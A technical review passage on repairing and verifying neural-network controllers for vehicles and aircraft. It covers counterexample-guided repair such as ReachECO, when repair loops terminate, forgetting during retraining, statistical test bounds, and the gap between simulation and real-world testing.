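Repair terminates because each new requirement rules out the controller that just failed, and a finite grid of cells with finitely many actions allows only finitely many controllers. Neural network weights do not form a finite set of candidates in this way, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that repair from counterexamples may never end if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs.

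The algorithm returns "unknown" when it has stepped back to the starting time without finding a repair. This does not prove that the task is impossible, because the cells may be too coarse, the bounds too loose or the list of actions too short, or the solver may have run out of time.

Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments use short lists of actions. The search is still complete with a short list if it always tries the actions of some controller that the verifier could certify, but a designer usually cannot check this beforehand.

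### Three benchmarks

ReachECO certified all nine controllers in the experiments, one of them without any change.

| | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Car among obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Controllers certified | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Cells changed | 91 on average | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time | 2 s on average | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |
| Average reward | from 2,434 to 3,861 | same, same, from 3.00 to 3.06 | not reported |

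In the cruise-control task, a car must avoid hitting the one ahead, which drives at constant speed. Before the repair, the five controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 sampled runs. Afterwards none crashed, and the safety proof covers all future time. The average reward also rose, because each collision carries a large penalty. The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the task tests the repair algorithm on an unrealistic vehicle.

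The cruise-control figures in the table come from runs in which ReachECO was given the exact losing set. When it was told only that collisions are unsafe, and full braking was the only repair allowed, it took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells. To measure how much recording losing states helps, Kresse and colleagues limited the starting distance to 30 metres and allowed 11 actions in the search. Repair took 163 seconds on average without a record, 29 seconds when the algorithm built one up, and 3 seconds with the exact set.

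In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches the dock. Some runs took more than 850 steps to verify. One controller broke the limit in about 24% of sampled runs from the starting set, yet repairing it changed less than 0.001% of the cells. But the patch added about 6,400 lookup tables to a circuit of roughly 6,900, nearly doubling its size.

The docking controller needed no change because it was safe from every state in the starting set, but that result depends on the choice of set. The controller broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock, and part of that circle lies outside the set.

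None of the 1,000 sampled runs of the car among obstacles was unsafe, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare failure or only a false alarm, since either would have blocked the proof.

### Comparison with retraining

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues also built loops that fine-tune the controller on the failures a verifier finds. The table shows how often and how much the repaired controllers' commands differ from the original ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

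| Method | Certified | Time | States with a changed command | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Losing set known* | | | | |
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, cell-based controller | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, standard network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Local patches, standard network | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| *Losing set unknown* | | | | |
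| ReachECO | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning on the robustness value, standard network | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The fairest comparison is between ReachECO and fine-tuning of the cell-based controllers, since both methods started from the same kind of controller. Fine-tuning changed the command almost everywhere, and on average by nine times as much as ReachECO did. The standard network crashed in only 12.7% of sampled runs before any repair, so it needed less correction. The local patches changed even less than ReachECO did, but the verifier could not handle the patched network.

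A changed command is not necessarily worse, and two of the fine-tuning methods produced certified controllers. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured the damage from repair more directly. They divided the starting states of a pipe-following underwater vehicle into 2,000 regions, of which a verifier could prove 141 safe. A random search over the network's weights removed all sampled failures from 730 of the 896 regions that had any, but 9 of the 141 proofs no longer held. On mountain car, where a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, 29 of 366 proofs no longer held.

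They then rejected every change that made a sampled run from a proved region fail. No region lost its proof, but on mountain car the number of repaired regions fell from 189 to 123. Small changes to a network's weights can greatly change its performance, as *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) also warns. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) therefore try to keep the controller as close as possible to the original when they retrain it on the interventions of a backup safety controller.

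In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) also searched for the decisions responsible for a failure, but in a single run. They divided the mountain car controller's inputs into 252 cells and tried random actions until the car reached the top. They then moved each action back towards the original as far as they could with the run still succeeding. The repaired controller's actions still differed from the original's in 153 cells. The car makes fewer than 110 decisions before its deadline, so more than 40 of those changes cannot have affected the run. The guarantee covers one starting state, whereas ReachECO's covers the whole starting set.

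### Estimates instead of true states

ReachECO's controller receives the true state. Kresse and colleagues do not consider perception error, sensor noise or state estimation, so their guarantee does not apply to a car that measures distance with a camera.

To account for perception error, a repair would have to consider every state that could produce a given reading. In the braking example, where errors range from −2 to 3 metres, an estimate between 10 and 15 metres can come from any true distance between 7 and 17. At 10 m/s, a car can still stop in time from 17 metres but not from 7, yet the controller has to treat the two cases alike. A repair would therefore have to make the car brake at longer estimated distances, while it can still stop from every true distance consistent with the reading.

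The forward analysis would also have to follow several actions from each box, one for each cell the estimate might fall in. Changing a cell would affect a wider range of true states, and repairs would conflict more often. A perception contract could supply the range of estimates, but the proof would then depend on the perception system meeting that contract.

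## What each counterexample changes, and whether the loop ends

When a proof fails, ReachECO changes the command in a few cells of the state space. After a failure, other loops retrain a network, widen an error model or exclude certain weather from the safety claim. The choice of response affects how many failures a loop has to find, what else changes and whether the search ends.

| Case | Counterexample | Search method | What changes | Reach of the change |
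|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car controller, Ghosh and colleagues | unsafe simulator run | Bayesian optimisation | error bounds in the surrogate, then controller parameters | box around a cluster of similar states; the parameters apply everywhere |
| Car detector, Dreossi and colleagues | misread image | sampling of scenes | training images, then network weights | no set limit |
| Taxiing aircraft, Fremont and colleagues | run that strays from the centreline | random and Halton sampling | mix of training images, then network weights | no set limit |
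| Landing aircraft and racing drone, Li and colleagues | starting states and conditions whose reachable set leaves the safe region | reachability analysis | range of conditions and the contract | region of conditions |
| Pendulum and lidar drone, Yang and colleagues | state where the Lyapunov function does not fall enough | gradient search | controller, estimator and Lyapunov function | no set limit |
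| Camera-based controller, Ma and colleagues | starting state with wide verified bounds | verifier | controller weights | no set limit |
| Cell-based controller, Kresse and colleagues | box of states from which the next step may be unsafe | reachability analysis | commands in selected cells | one cell at a time |

For many failures, engineers could choose among several of these changes. If an aircraft veers off the centreline because of its own shadow, for example, they could add afternoon images to the training set, make the controller respond less strongly to the estimate, or stop using the system on sunny afternoons.

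When a loop retrains a network, the designer doesn't choose which inputs the change affects. Loops that work with boxes, conditions or cells give the designer more control over this.

### Perception or control

A failed run is a failure of the whole closed loop, and the record of the run does not show which part to change. In a simulator, engineers can investigate by repeating the run with one part replaced.

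Engineers can give the controller exact measurements instead of the network's estimates. If the vehicle is then safe, as the taxiing aircraft was, perception errors were necessary for the failure, though a different controller might still have tolerated them.

This test can also hide a perception fault, because a controller tuned to a biased network can fail when the bias is removed. In the braking example, a threshold of 17 metres is safe with a network that overestimates the distance by 2 to 6 metres. If an unusual scene raises the error to 7.5 metres, the car brakes at 9.5 metres and hits the obstacle. With exact measurements, it would brake at 17 metres, 2 metres earlier than the specification allows. Both runs fail, so an engineer might blame the controller, although an unusually large perception error caused the crash.

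Another option is to keep the network and replace the controller. If the new run is safe, the new controller would have prevented this failure, but it may cause others, as the higher braking threshold did in rain.

The new controller also takes the vehicle through different states, where the camera records different images and the network makes different errors. A safe run may mean that the controller can handle bad estimates, or only that it never received any. Replaying the recorded estimates can't show which, because they belong to positions that the vehicle no longer passes through. In Miao and colleagues' cruise-control tests, the correction worked much better with some controllers than with others, but the tests didn't distinguish between these two explanations.

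A more general test checks whether any controller could tolerate the observed errors by looking for situations that produce the same estimate but require different commands. With errors from −2 to 3 metres, the car must not brake while its estimate is above 13 metres, because in rain it would still be more than 15 metres from the obstacle. In glare, an estimate of 13 metres means that the obstacle is 10 metres away and it is already too late to brake. No rule that uses only the current estimate, threshold or otherwise, can work in both conditions.

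This conclusion depends on what information the controller receives. A car with a rain sensor could use a threshold of 12 metres in rain and 14 in glare, and meet the specification in both with the same network. The test can also be misleading when engineers apply it to a model of the errors, such as Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate, because the model's bounds may be too loose.

### Automated diagnosis

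Driving software usually has more than two components, which makes diagnosis harder. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that small failures in early components often become visible only in later ones. It also reports that failures are often concentrated in the planning module, which chooses the vehicle's path, so the cause is not necessarily the camera network.

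*MoDitector* (2025) describes a testing method that measures each module's errors separately. It assesses planning by checking the planned path for collisions with objects the earlier modules detected, and control by comparing the vehicle's actual movement with the plan. The method therefore records no planning error when the planned path hits an undetected car, even if a more cautious planner would have avoided the crash.

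MoDitector also considers only errors within a fixed time window before the failure. This removes many irrelevant errors, but the window must be long enough to include the decision that mattered. In ReachECO's braking example, the car needed to brake at the second-to-last decision before the crash.

HINT, a tool described in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation and Intent Analysis* (2026), searches for the module whose behaviour best explains a failure. This may not be the first module to behave abnormally. HINT uses the timing of each inconsistency and the module's position in the chain from sensors to commands. It is meant to exclude modules that only passed on an earlier error, compensated for one, or behaved oddly for an unrelated reason. It produces a plausible explanation, which engineers would still have to test by correcting the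 module and repeating the run.

A run can be repeated only if a simulator can recreate its scenario. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites ROCAS, a tool that reruns a scenario many times while altering software and physical parameters. The paper instead proposes working only from the recording of an incident, which is useful after a failure on a real road but gives up the evidence from changing one factor at a time. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix was confined to a single file. The part that is easiest to fix may therefore not be the only one that contributed to the failure.

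An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into a path, so it has no separate perception component to replace. *CorrectAD* (2025) instead attributes failures to features of the scene. It prompts an AI model to examine video of a collision from six viewpoints and decide whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused it. The answer could help engineers choose new training scenes, but the prompt has no category for a bad decision in a scene that the planner interpreted correctly.

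### How far to generalise from a failure

A loop that corrects too little after each failure keeps finding similar ones. Suppose each counterexample corrects the design over only a tenth of each condition's range. With two conditions, 100 corrections can cover every combination, but with six it takes a million.

Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate generalises narrowly, but their loop needed at most 40 failed runs in either experiment. Each new surrogate led to new values for only two controller parameters, which affect the car's behaviour in many states at once.

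Jha and Seshia relate the number of examples to the teaching dimension, a measure from machine learning theory of how many examples a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to identify any one design in a class. If a controller brakes at or below some whole number of metres, two examples identify it, such as braking at 12 metres and not braking at 13. If a controller makes a separate braking decision in each of 1,000 cells, the teacher has to give all 1,000 decisions, because none of them determines another.

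When only one design in the class is correct, a loop needs at least as many examples in the worst case as the teaching dimension. It can need far fewer when many designs satisfy the specification. Jha and Seshia also prove that solving the synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for the general case.

Generalising too far rules out designs or conditions that would have worked. For the landing system, excluding every sun angle that caused glare would also have prevented safe landings in dimmer light. For a controller, generalising too far can leave no acceptable parameters, or only very cautious ones.

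How broad a set of states each counterexample should affect depends partly on which variables the designer records. Ghosh and colleagues recommend adding the colour of a nearby car to the surrogate's state if perception is sensitive to it. Failures with orange cars would then widen the error bounds only for orange cars, though this helps only if the controller also receives the colour as an input. They also suggest using more clusters if the fitted bounds are too wide, so that each bound covers a smaller group of states.

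### Forgetting

Training on new failures can make a network worse at cases it previously handled, an effect called forgetting. In the car-detector experiment, Dreossi and colleagues evaluated each retrained network on failures from earlier rounds, which tests for forgetting directly. The table gives the precision, averaged over five experiments.

| Network | Failures from round 1 | Failures from round 2 | Failures from round 3 |
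|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | – | – |
| Best after first retraining | 82% | 59% | – |
| Best after second retraining | 86% | 82% | 53% |
| Best after third retraining | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Other three after third retraining | 71–75% | 77–81% | 76–79% |

The networks in each round differed in how many counterexamples went into the training set. After the third retraining, the best network lost only a little precision on earlier failures, but the other three lost more than 10 percentage points on those from the first round, even though the earlier counterexamples were still in the training set. Precision on the original test images stayed at 98% or above throughout, so an engineer who checked only those images would have missed the decline.

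Retraining caused similar losses in other systems. Retraining with extra images of the runway crossing made the taxiing aircraft less reliable overall, and Lu and colleagues' repairs invalidated some existing safety proofs. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned cruise-control networks for another 200,000 time steps with rewards based on the robustness value. The reward fell substantially in some runs, and none of the controllers was safe in every sampled test.

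A common remedy is to mix new failures with examples of behaviour worth keeping. Kresse and colleagues included safe transitions from the original controller in their other fine-tuning experiments, but the cell-based controllers' commands still changed almost everywhere. Lu and colleagues' stricter rule for accepting changes preserved the proofs but left more failures unrepaired. ReachECO limits the damage by changing commands only in the repaired cells, though the vehicle may then reach the other cells from different directions or at different times.

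In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter treat past failures as strict constraints. Each round solves the problem

minimise J(θ) subject to s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ found so far

where θ stands for the network's weights. J measures lost performance, such as the training error or the distance from the original weights. The value s is at least zero when the network meets the requirement at xᵢ, much like a robustness value. Ordinary training can accept an error on one image to improve the average over the others, but a solution to this problem must handle every listed counterexample. It can still get worse on inputs that are not on the list, to the extent that J allows.

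### Finite and continuous candidates

A loop always ends if it has finitely many candidates, keeps every counterexample and can solve each round exactly, because each failure permanently rules out at least the current candidate. The number of candidates therefore limits the number of rounds, but this limit may be far too high to be useful, since 40 unknown bits allow about a trillion candidates.

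With continuous parameters, a loop can make progress in every round without finishing. Suppose a threshold θ must be at least as large as every number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so any θ of 1 or more is correct. While θ is below 1, the search returns the midpoint between θ and 1, which is a valid counterexample. If θ starts below 1, a learner that moves it exactly to each counterexample never reaches 1, but a learner that adds a margin of 0.1 each time passes 1 after a few rounds.

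| Round | θ without a margin | θ with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | finished |

Without a margin, the remaining distance halves in every round and never reaches zero. The margin makes θ rise by more than 0.1 each round, so the loop must end within ten rounds for any sequence of counterexamples.

The margin can also make the loop falsely report failure. If θ may not exceed 1.02, the learner with a margin of 0.1 finds no permitted value in the third round, although every θ from 1 to 1.02 is correct. With a margin of 0.02, the loop finds a correct value, θ = 1.0075, in five rounds. A smaller margin makes the loop less likely to miss a narrow range of safe designs, but may require more rounds.

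### Repairing neural networks

Boetius and colleagues prove that the choice of counterexample can determine whether a loop ends. In one of their examples, θ must be at least as large as every number from 0 to 1 inclusive, and the learner chooses the smallest θ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, it returns 1, and the loop ends after one correction. A verifier that may return any counterexample could instead produce 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each of these is a genuine counterexample, but θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

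They obtain the following results for repair loops. A linear model here is one whose satisfaction value depends linearly on the input.

| Model and inputs | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | worst | yes |
| Single neuron, inputs in a box | worst, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | worst | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | worst | no |
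| Any model, including linear ones | any | no |

The positive results hold because the worst input is always at one of the permitted region's finitely many corners. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move when the weights change. Most practical specifications concern bounded inputs, so the unresolved case matters most for neural networks. These results are about a network's output for a single input. Repairing behaviour over a whole run is harder because each command changes later inputs.

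If a repair loop ends, its result provably also solves the original problem, which has a constraint for every permitted input. If each round finds only a local minimum of the objective J, the final result is a local minimum too.

The experiments repaired networks that recognise handwritten digits and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Accepting any counterexample caused no practical difficulty. Searching for the worst counterexample usually reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer, so in most cases the loop was faster overall when it accepted the first counterexample found. For the digit networks, the experiments also tested a gradient-based falsifier and used the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. The falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

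### Kinds of counterexample

Jha and Seshia study which designs a loop can learn when there are infinitely many candidates. They assume that examples can be ranked by size, such as the length of a run, and compare four kinds of counterexample:

- **arbitrary:** any failure;
- **minimal:** the smallest failure;
- **constant-bounded:** a failure below a fixed size, such as one within the first 10 seconds of a run;
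- **positive-bounded:** a failure smaller than the largest correct example so far, as when engineers search for bugs by altering successful runs.

A loop can learn from arbitrary counterexamples whatever it can learn from minimal ones, because the learner can take any counterexample and test each smaller example until it finds the smallest failure. Constant-bounded counterexamples are weaker, because a 10-second simulation cannot distinguish a safe controller from one that first fails after 20 seconds.

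Positive-bounded counterexamples have a size limit that depends on the examples the learner has already received. They are weaker than arbitrary counterexamples if the learner can store every example. If its memory is limited, they make some classes of design learnable and others unlearnable. Some classes become learnable because the learner can use the size limit to recover examples it had to discard, by proposing trial designs and noting which ones produce a counterexample.

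Different assumptions explain the apparent conflict between Jha and Seshia's result on minimal counterexamples and Boetius and colleagues' finding that using the worst counterexample can determine whether the loop ends. Jha and Seshia represent examples as whole numbers, so only finitely many are smaller than any given counterexample, and their learner can test them all by proposing whatever trial designs it needs. Boetius and colleagues consider a continuous range of inputs and a fixed rule for updating the model. With a different rule, such as one that adds a margin, the loop in their threshold example would also end with arbitrary counterexamples.

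Jha and Seshia count a loop as successful if it eventually settles on a correct design, even if it cannot detect this, but an engineer needs a rule for stopping. Ghosh and colleagues' 2021 algorithm stops and reports failure when relearning produces the same surrogate as in the previous round. This can happen after a rear-end collision, which the braking surrogate does not model. The rule may stop the loop too early, because another controller that is safe on the same surrogate might have passed the simulator test. It also doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, since the fitted bounds can keep changing by ever smaller amounts.

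## What the guarantees cover

When a loop ends, the engineers have a design and a claim about its safety. The table lists the claims in this literature from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of claim | Case | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found within a budget | Lane keeping and braking, Ghosh and colleagues | The search would have found a failure if there was one |
| | Car detector, Dreossi and colleagues | The same, and generated scenes resemble real roads |
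| Statistical estimate of the failure rate | Taxiing aircraft, with failures in about 14% of runs | The sampled conditions match those of real use, including how often each occurs |
| Proof that depends on perception | Landing aircraft and racing drone, Li and colleagues | Every estimate in a run lies within the contract |
| | Camera-based controller, Ma and colleagues | Every real image lies close to a generated one, and new starting states come from the sampled distribution |
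| Proof over a complete mathematical model | Pendulum and lidar drone, Yang and colleagues | The equations for motion and sensor are exact |
| | Cell-based controllers, Kresse and colleagues | The controller receives the true state, and the model of motion contains the real motion |

This order ranks the guarantees by how strong their conclusions are if their premises are true. It does not rank how much evidence they provide about real vehicles, since the proofs in the last two rows leave out cameras. A few hundred drives in a real car may justify more trust in it than a theorem about the equations that model it.

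### Chosen tests and random tests

A failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, take a concept from software engineering to describe this. The operational profile is a probability distribution over the situations that a system meets in use. They define the probability of failure per scenario as

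pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x is a fully specified scenario, Op(x) is its probability density under the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in x and 0 otherwise. In words, pfs is the chance of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use.

A falsifier that uses Bayesian optimisation chooses each test based on earlier results, so its tests are neither representative nor independent. If 10,000 such tests find no failures, there may be none, or the search may have skipped a whole region of failures because a few early runs nearby went well.

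A long list of failures is equally hard to interpret, because a falsifier may find hundreds of versions of an event that almost never happens. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the bugs were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such bugs hardly changes the failure rate. Software engineers therefore distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates the finished system's reliability.

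Engineers can estimate the failure rate in use from deliberately chosen tests if they know how to weight them. Suppose a car fails in 4% of drives in the dark and 0.1% of drives in daylight. If half the tests take place in the dark, 2.05% of all tests fail. If only a tenth of real drives take place in the dark, the failure rate in use is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.49%. This calculation requires the true proportions of dark and daylight drives, and tests drawn at random within each group, but the record of a guided search usually provides neither.

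### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in a random scenario. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, and a worse system would be even less likely to pass them all. After 300 tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

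To find the number of tests for another failure rate, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

When p is small, about 3/p tests without a failure support an upper bound of p on the failure probability at 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the engineers need 473 tests in total, instead of about 300, to support a 1% bound.

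The 95% describes the procedure. If a system's failure rate is 1% or more, engineers who follow the procedure will approve it at most one time in twenty.

The tests must also be independent. Three hundred images from one drive share the same weather, road and camera, so they count as far fewer than 300 tests. Zhao and colleagues add that the usual models assume a constant failure probability, which a software update or a changing environment can alter.

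Very rare events require an impractical number of tests on real roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

### Why the tests must be fresh

A counterexample-guided loop rejects every candidate that fails a situation on the list, so the final candidate's perfect score on the list is not evidence of how it performs in other situations. In an extreme case, a controller could store the right command for each of 300 listed situations and fail in half of all others.

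Selection causes a similar problem even when no candidate has learned from the tests. Suppose engineers build 20 candidates, each with a failure rate of 1%, and give each one 300 new random tests. Any one candidate passes them all with probability 0.049, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 63%

If the engineers report only that the winner had no failures, they will probably claim a failure rate below 1% for a system whose actual rate is 1% or higher.

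Engineers can correct for testing 20 candidates by dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. Each candidate then needs about 600 clean tests instead of 300. This works only if the engineers choose all the candidates before they see any results. In a synthesis loop, each result influences the next design, so they would have to count every design the loop might have produced.

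It is simpler to freeze the design and then draw a new set of tests. If the design fails a test and the engineers change it, they need another new set. They can add the failed test to the training data, but they can't use the old set to certify the new design.

The same rule applies to fitted models of perception, such as the landing contract, whose conformance figure comes from the samples that shaped it.

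### A bound from Bayesian optimisation

A guided search can support a probabilistic claim if its statistical model is right. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the true robustness value is at least the model's lower bound m(w) − kσ(w) at every setting w simultaneously. If this bound is positive throughout the search space, including between the tested settings, then with the same probability the space contains no counterexample.

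The argument needs several assumptions:

- The robustness value varies no more sharply than the statistical model allows, and the engineers know a limit on its roughness.
- If repeated simulations of one setting give different results, very large random deviations are rare.
- The factor k is large enough for that roughness, that noise and the chosen δ. A customary value such as 2 may be too small.

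A simpler version of the argument shows why smoothness matters. Suppose fog density runs from 0 to 1, and the closest distance to an obstacle changes by at most 10 metres per unit of density. If a run at density 0.5 passes with 2 metres to spare, every density between 0.3 and 0.7 is safe too. But if the detector loses the obstacle completely at 0.6, the distance changes abruptly and the conclusion is false, which no test at 0.5 could reveal.

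The resulting probability is the confidence that the simulator contains no counterexample in the searched range. It is not a failure rate, and it does not depend on how often drivers encounter each condition.

### From the simulator to the track

The bounds above apply to a real vehicle only if the tests represent it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this at a test facility in California with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, paused and continued. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the dummy came within 2.5 metres of each other.

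The researchers first simulated 1,294 variations of the dummy's timing in a digital copy of the site, and 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven cases and ran each several times on the track.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision. Overall, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and 93.3% of those based on simulated safe cases were safe. This is good evidence that simulation can help testers pick worthwhile track tests, since unsafe cases were rare in the simulator.

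The track data are much weaker evidence that a simulated pass means the car is safe than that a simulated failure means it is unsafe. Of 10,000 simulated variations, about 200 would fail, and at the rate measured on the track, 125 of those would be unsafe in reality. If just 1.3% of the other 9,800 were also unsafe, simulation would miss as many dangerous cases as it found. Only 15 simulated passes were run on the track, and one was unsafe, so the data cannot exclude a rate of 1.3% or even 20%. Excluding 1.3% would take about 230 runs of randomly chosen passes with no unsafe result. At the team's pace of about 25 runs per half-day, this would take more than nine half-days on the track, plus the setup, which took about eight people half a day.

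Simulation and real-world tests can disagree for many reasons. A team member started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and GPS errors shifted the car's starting position. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. Simulated lidar returned fewer points than real lidar, and Apollo ran on different hardware, which could alter its timing.

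Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's timing in four track runs and simulated each run five more times to separate timing errors from other errors. They compared trajectories with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in space or time. A shift of one metre at one point, or a delay of one second throughout, gives a distance of 1. The real and simulated trajectories were 5 to 11 units apart, and repeated simulations of one case differed by 1 to 4 units.

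If this distance has a proven upper limit, any case that is safe in simulation by more than that limit is also safe in reality. But the clearly safe cases had margins of only about 3 metres, so Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe track runs. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. A guarantee about perception alone would not have covered most of these failures.

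### Recent measurements of the gap

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving system used a neural network trained on real images to turn camera images directly into commands. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. Besides running full simulations, the team drove the real car with simulated sensor data and with real sensor data to which they added virtual objects.

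| Failed runs | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

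The simulator was wrong in both directions, and for the camera system the direction of the error depended on the room. A fixed adjustment, such as requiring a larger margin in simulation, would not correct these errors. On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the lidar system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles on the difficult course. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, so perception caused the real failures that the simulator had missed. The mixed sensor data came closest to reality, probably because it kept the real sensors' imperfections. These results come from a few runs with a small car, and the gap between simulation and reality may be larger or smaller for full-size vehicles.

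Other comparisons are more favourable. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 simulated scenes inside a real vehicle and had AI models interpret both versions. For 89% of the features compared, the models were either right in both versions or wrong in both. But the comparison used single images, not closed-loop runs.

Some quantities also transfer from simulation to reality better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compared simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The change of heading, the sideways slip and the rate of turn relative to speed matched, but the forces and the roll did not. Practitioners in the study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) likewise judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator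 adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

There is little evidence about whether simulators give correct test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found only eight that reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Many others compared images or trajectories, which may differ without affecting safety. They call for matched simulated and physical runs, counting how often the results agree, how often only the simulated run passes, and how often only the physical run passes. They also note that repeating a simulation reduces random error but not the model's errors. Three hundred simulated runs without a failure therefore bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

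Even a test track simplifies the real world. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists this as the main drawback of test tracks compared with tests in ordinary traffic, and adds that testers cannot reproduce environmental conditions there at will.

### Changes after deployment

A bound from random tests holds for the mixture of conditions in those tests. In the earlier example, the car had a failure rate of 0.49% when a tenth of its driving was in the dark. If winter raises that share to half, the rate rises to 2.05%, although the car behaves as it did before in each condition.

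A proof that covers every condition in a stated range holds regardless of how often each condition occurs. It stops applying when the vehicle leaves that range or when something outside the model changes, such as the camera. A conformance percentage, however, can change even within the range if the mix of conditions changes.

The J-turn controller performed much worse outside its training conditions. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from one initial condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran 1,152 simulated trials, varying the weather, the waiting time before the manoeuvre and other conditions. The car came within 10 degrees of a 180-degree turn in only 18.7% of the trials. In 16.9% of the trials, it also stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed over control. No part of the system had malfunctioned, so a search for hardware or software faults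 would not have revealed the problem.

The fall overstates the effect of new surroundings, because the trials also varied two of the controller's own settings, the speed and heading at which it moves to the next phase. The trials weighted every combination equally, so 16.9% is not a success rate for real use.

### What runtime monitors can add

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the conditions of a guarantee still hold. For the landing aircraft, it could reject an approach when the light is outside the range covered by the proof. This check is simple, but it misses anything the engineers did not list as a condition, such as a dirty lens.

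Monitoring perception itself is harder because the vehicle doesn't know its true state. Li and colleagues suggest using perception contracts for this, and say the main challenge is computing the set of possible true states for each estimate. This set is reliable only while the contract holds, so the monitor also needs evidence that doesn't come from that estimate.

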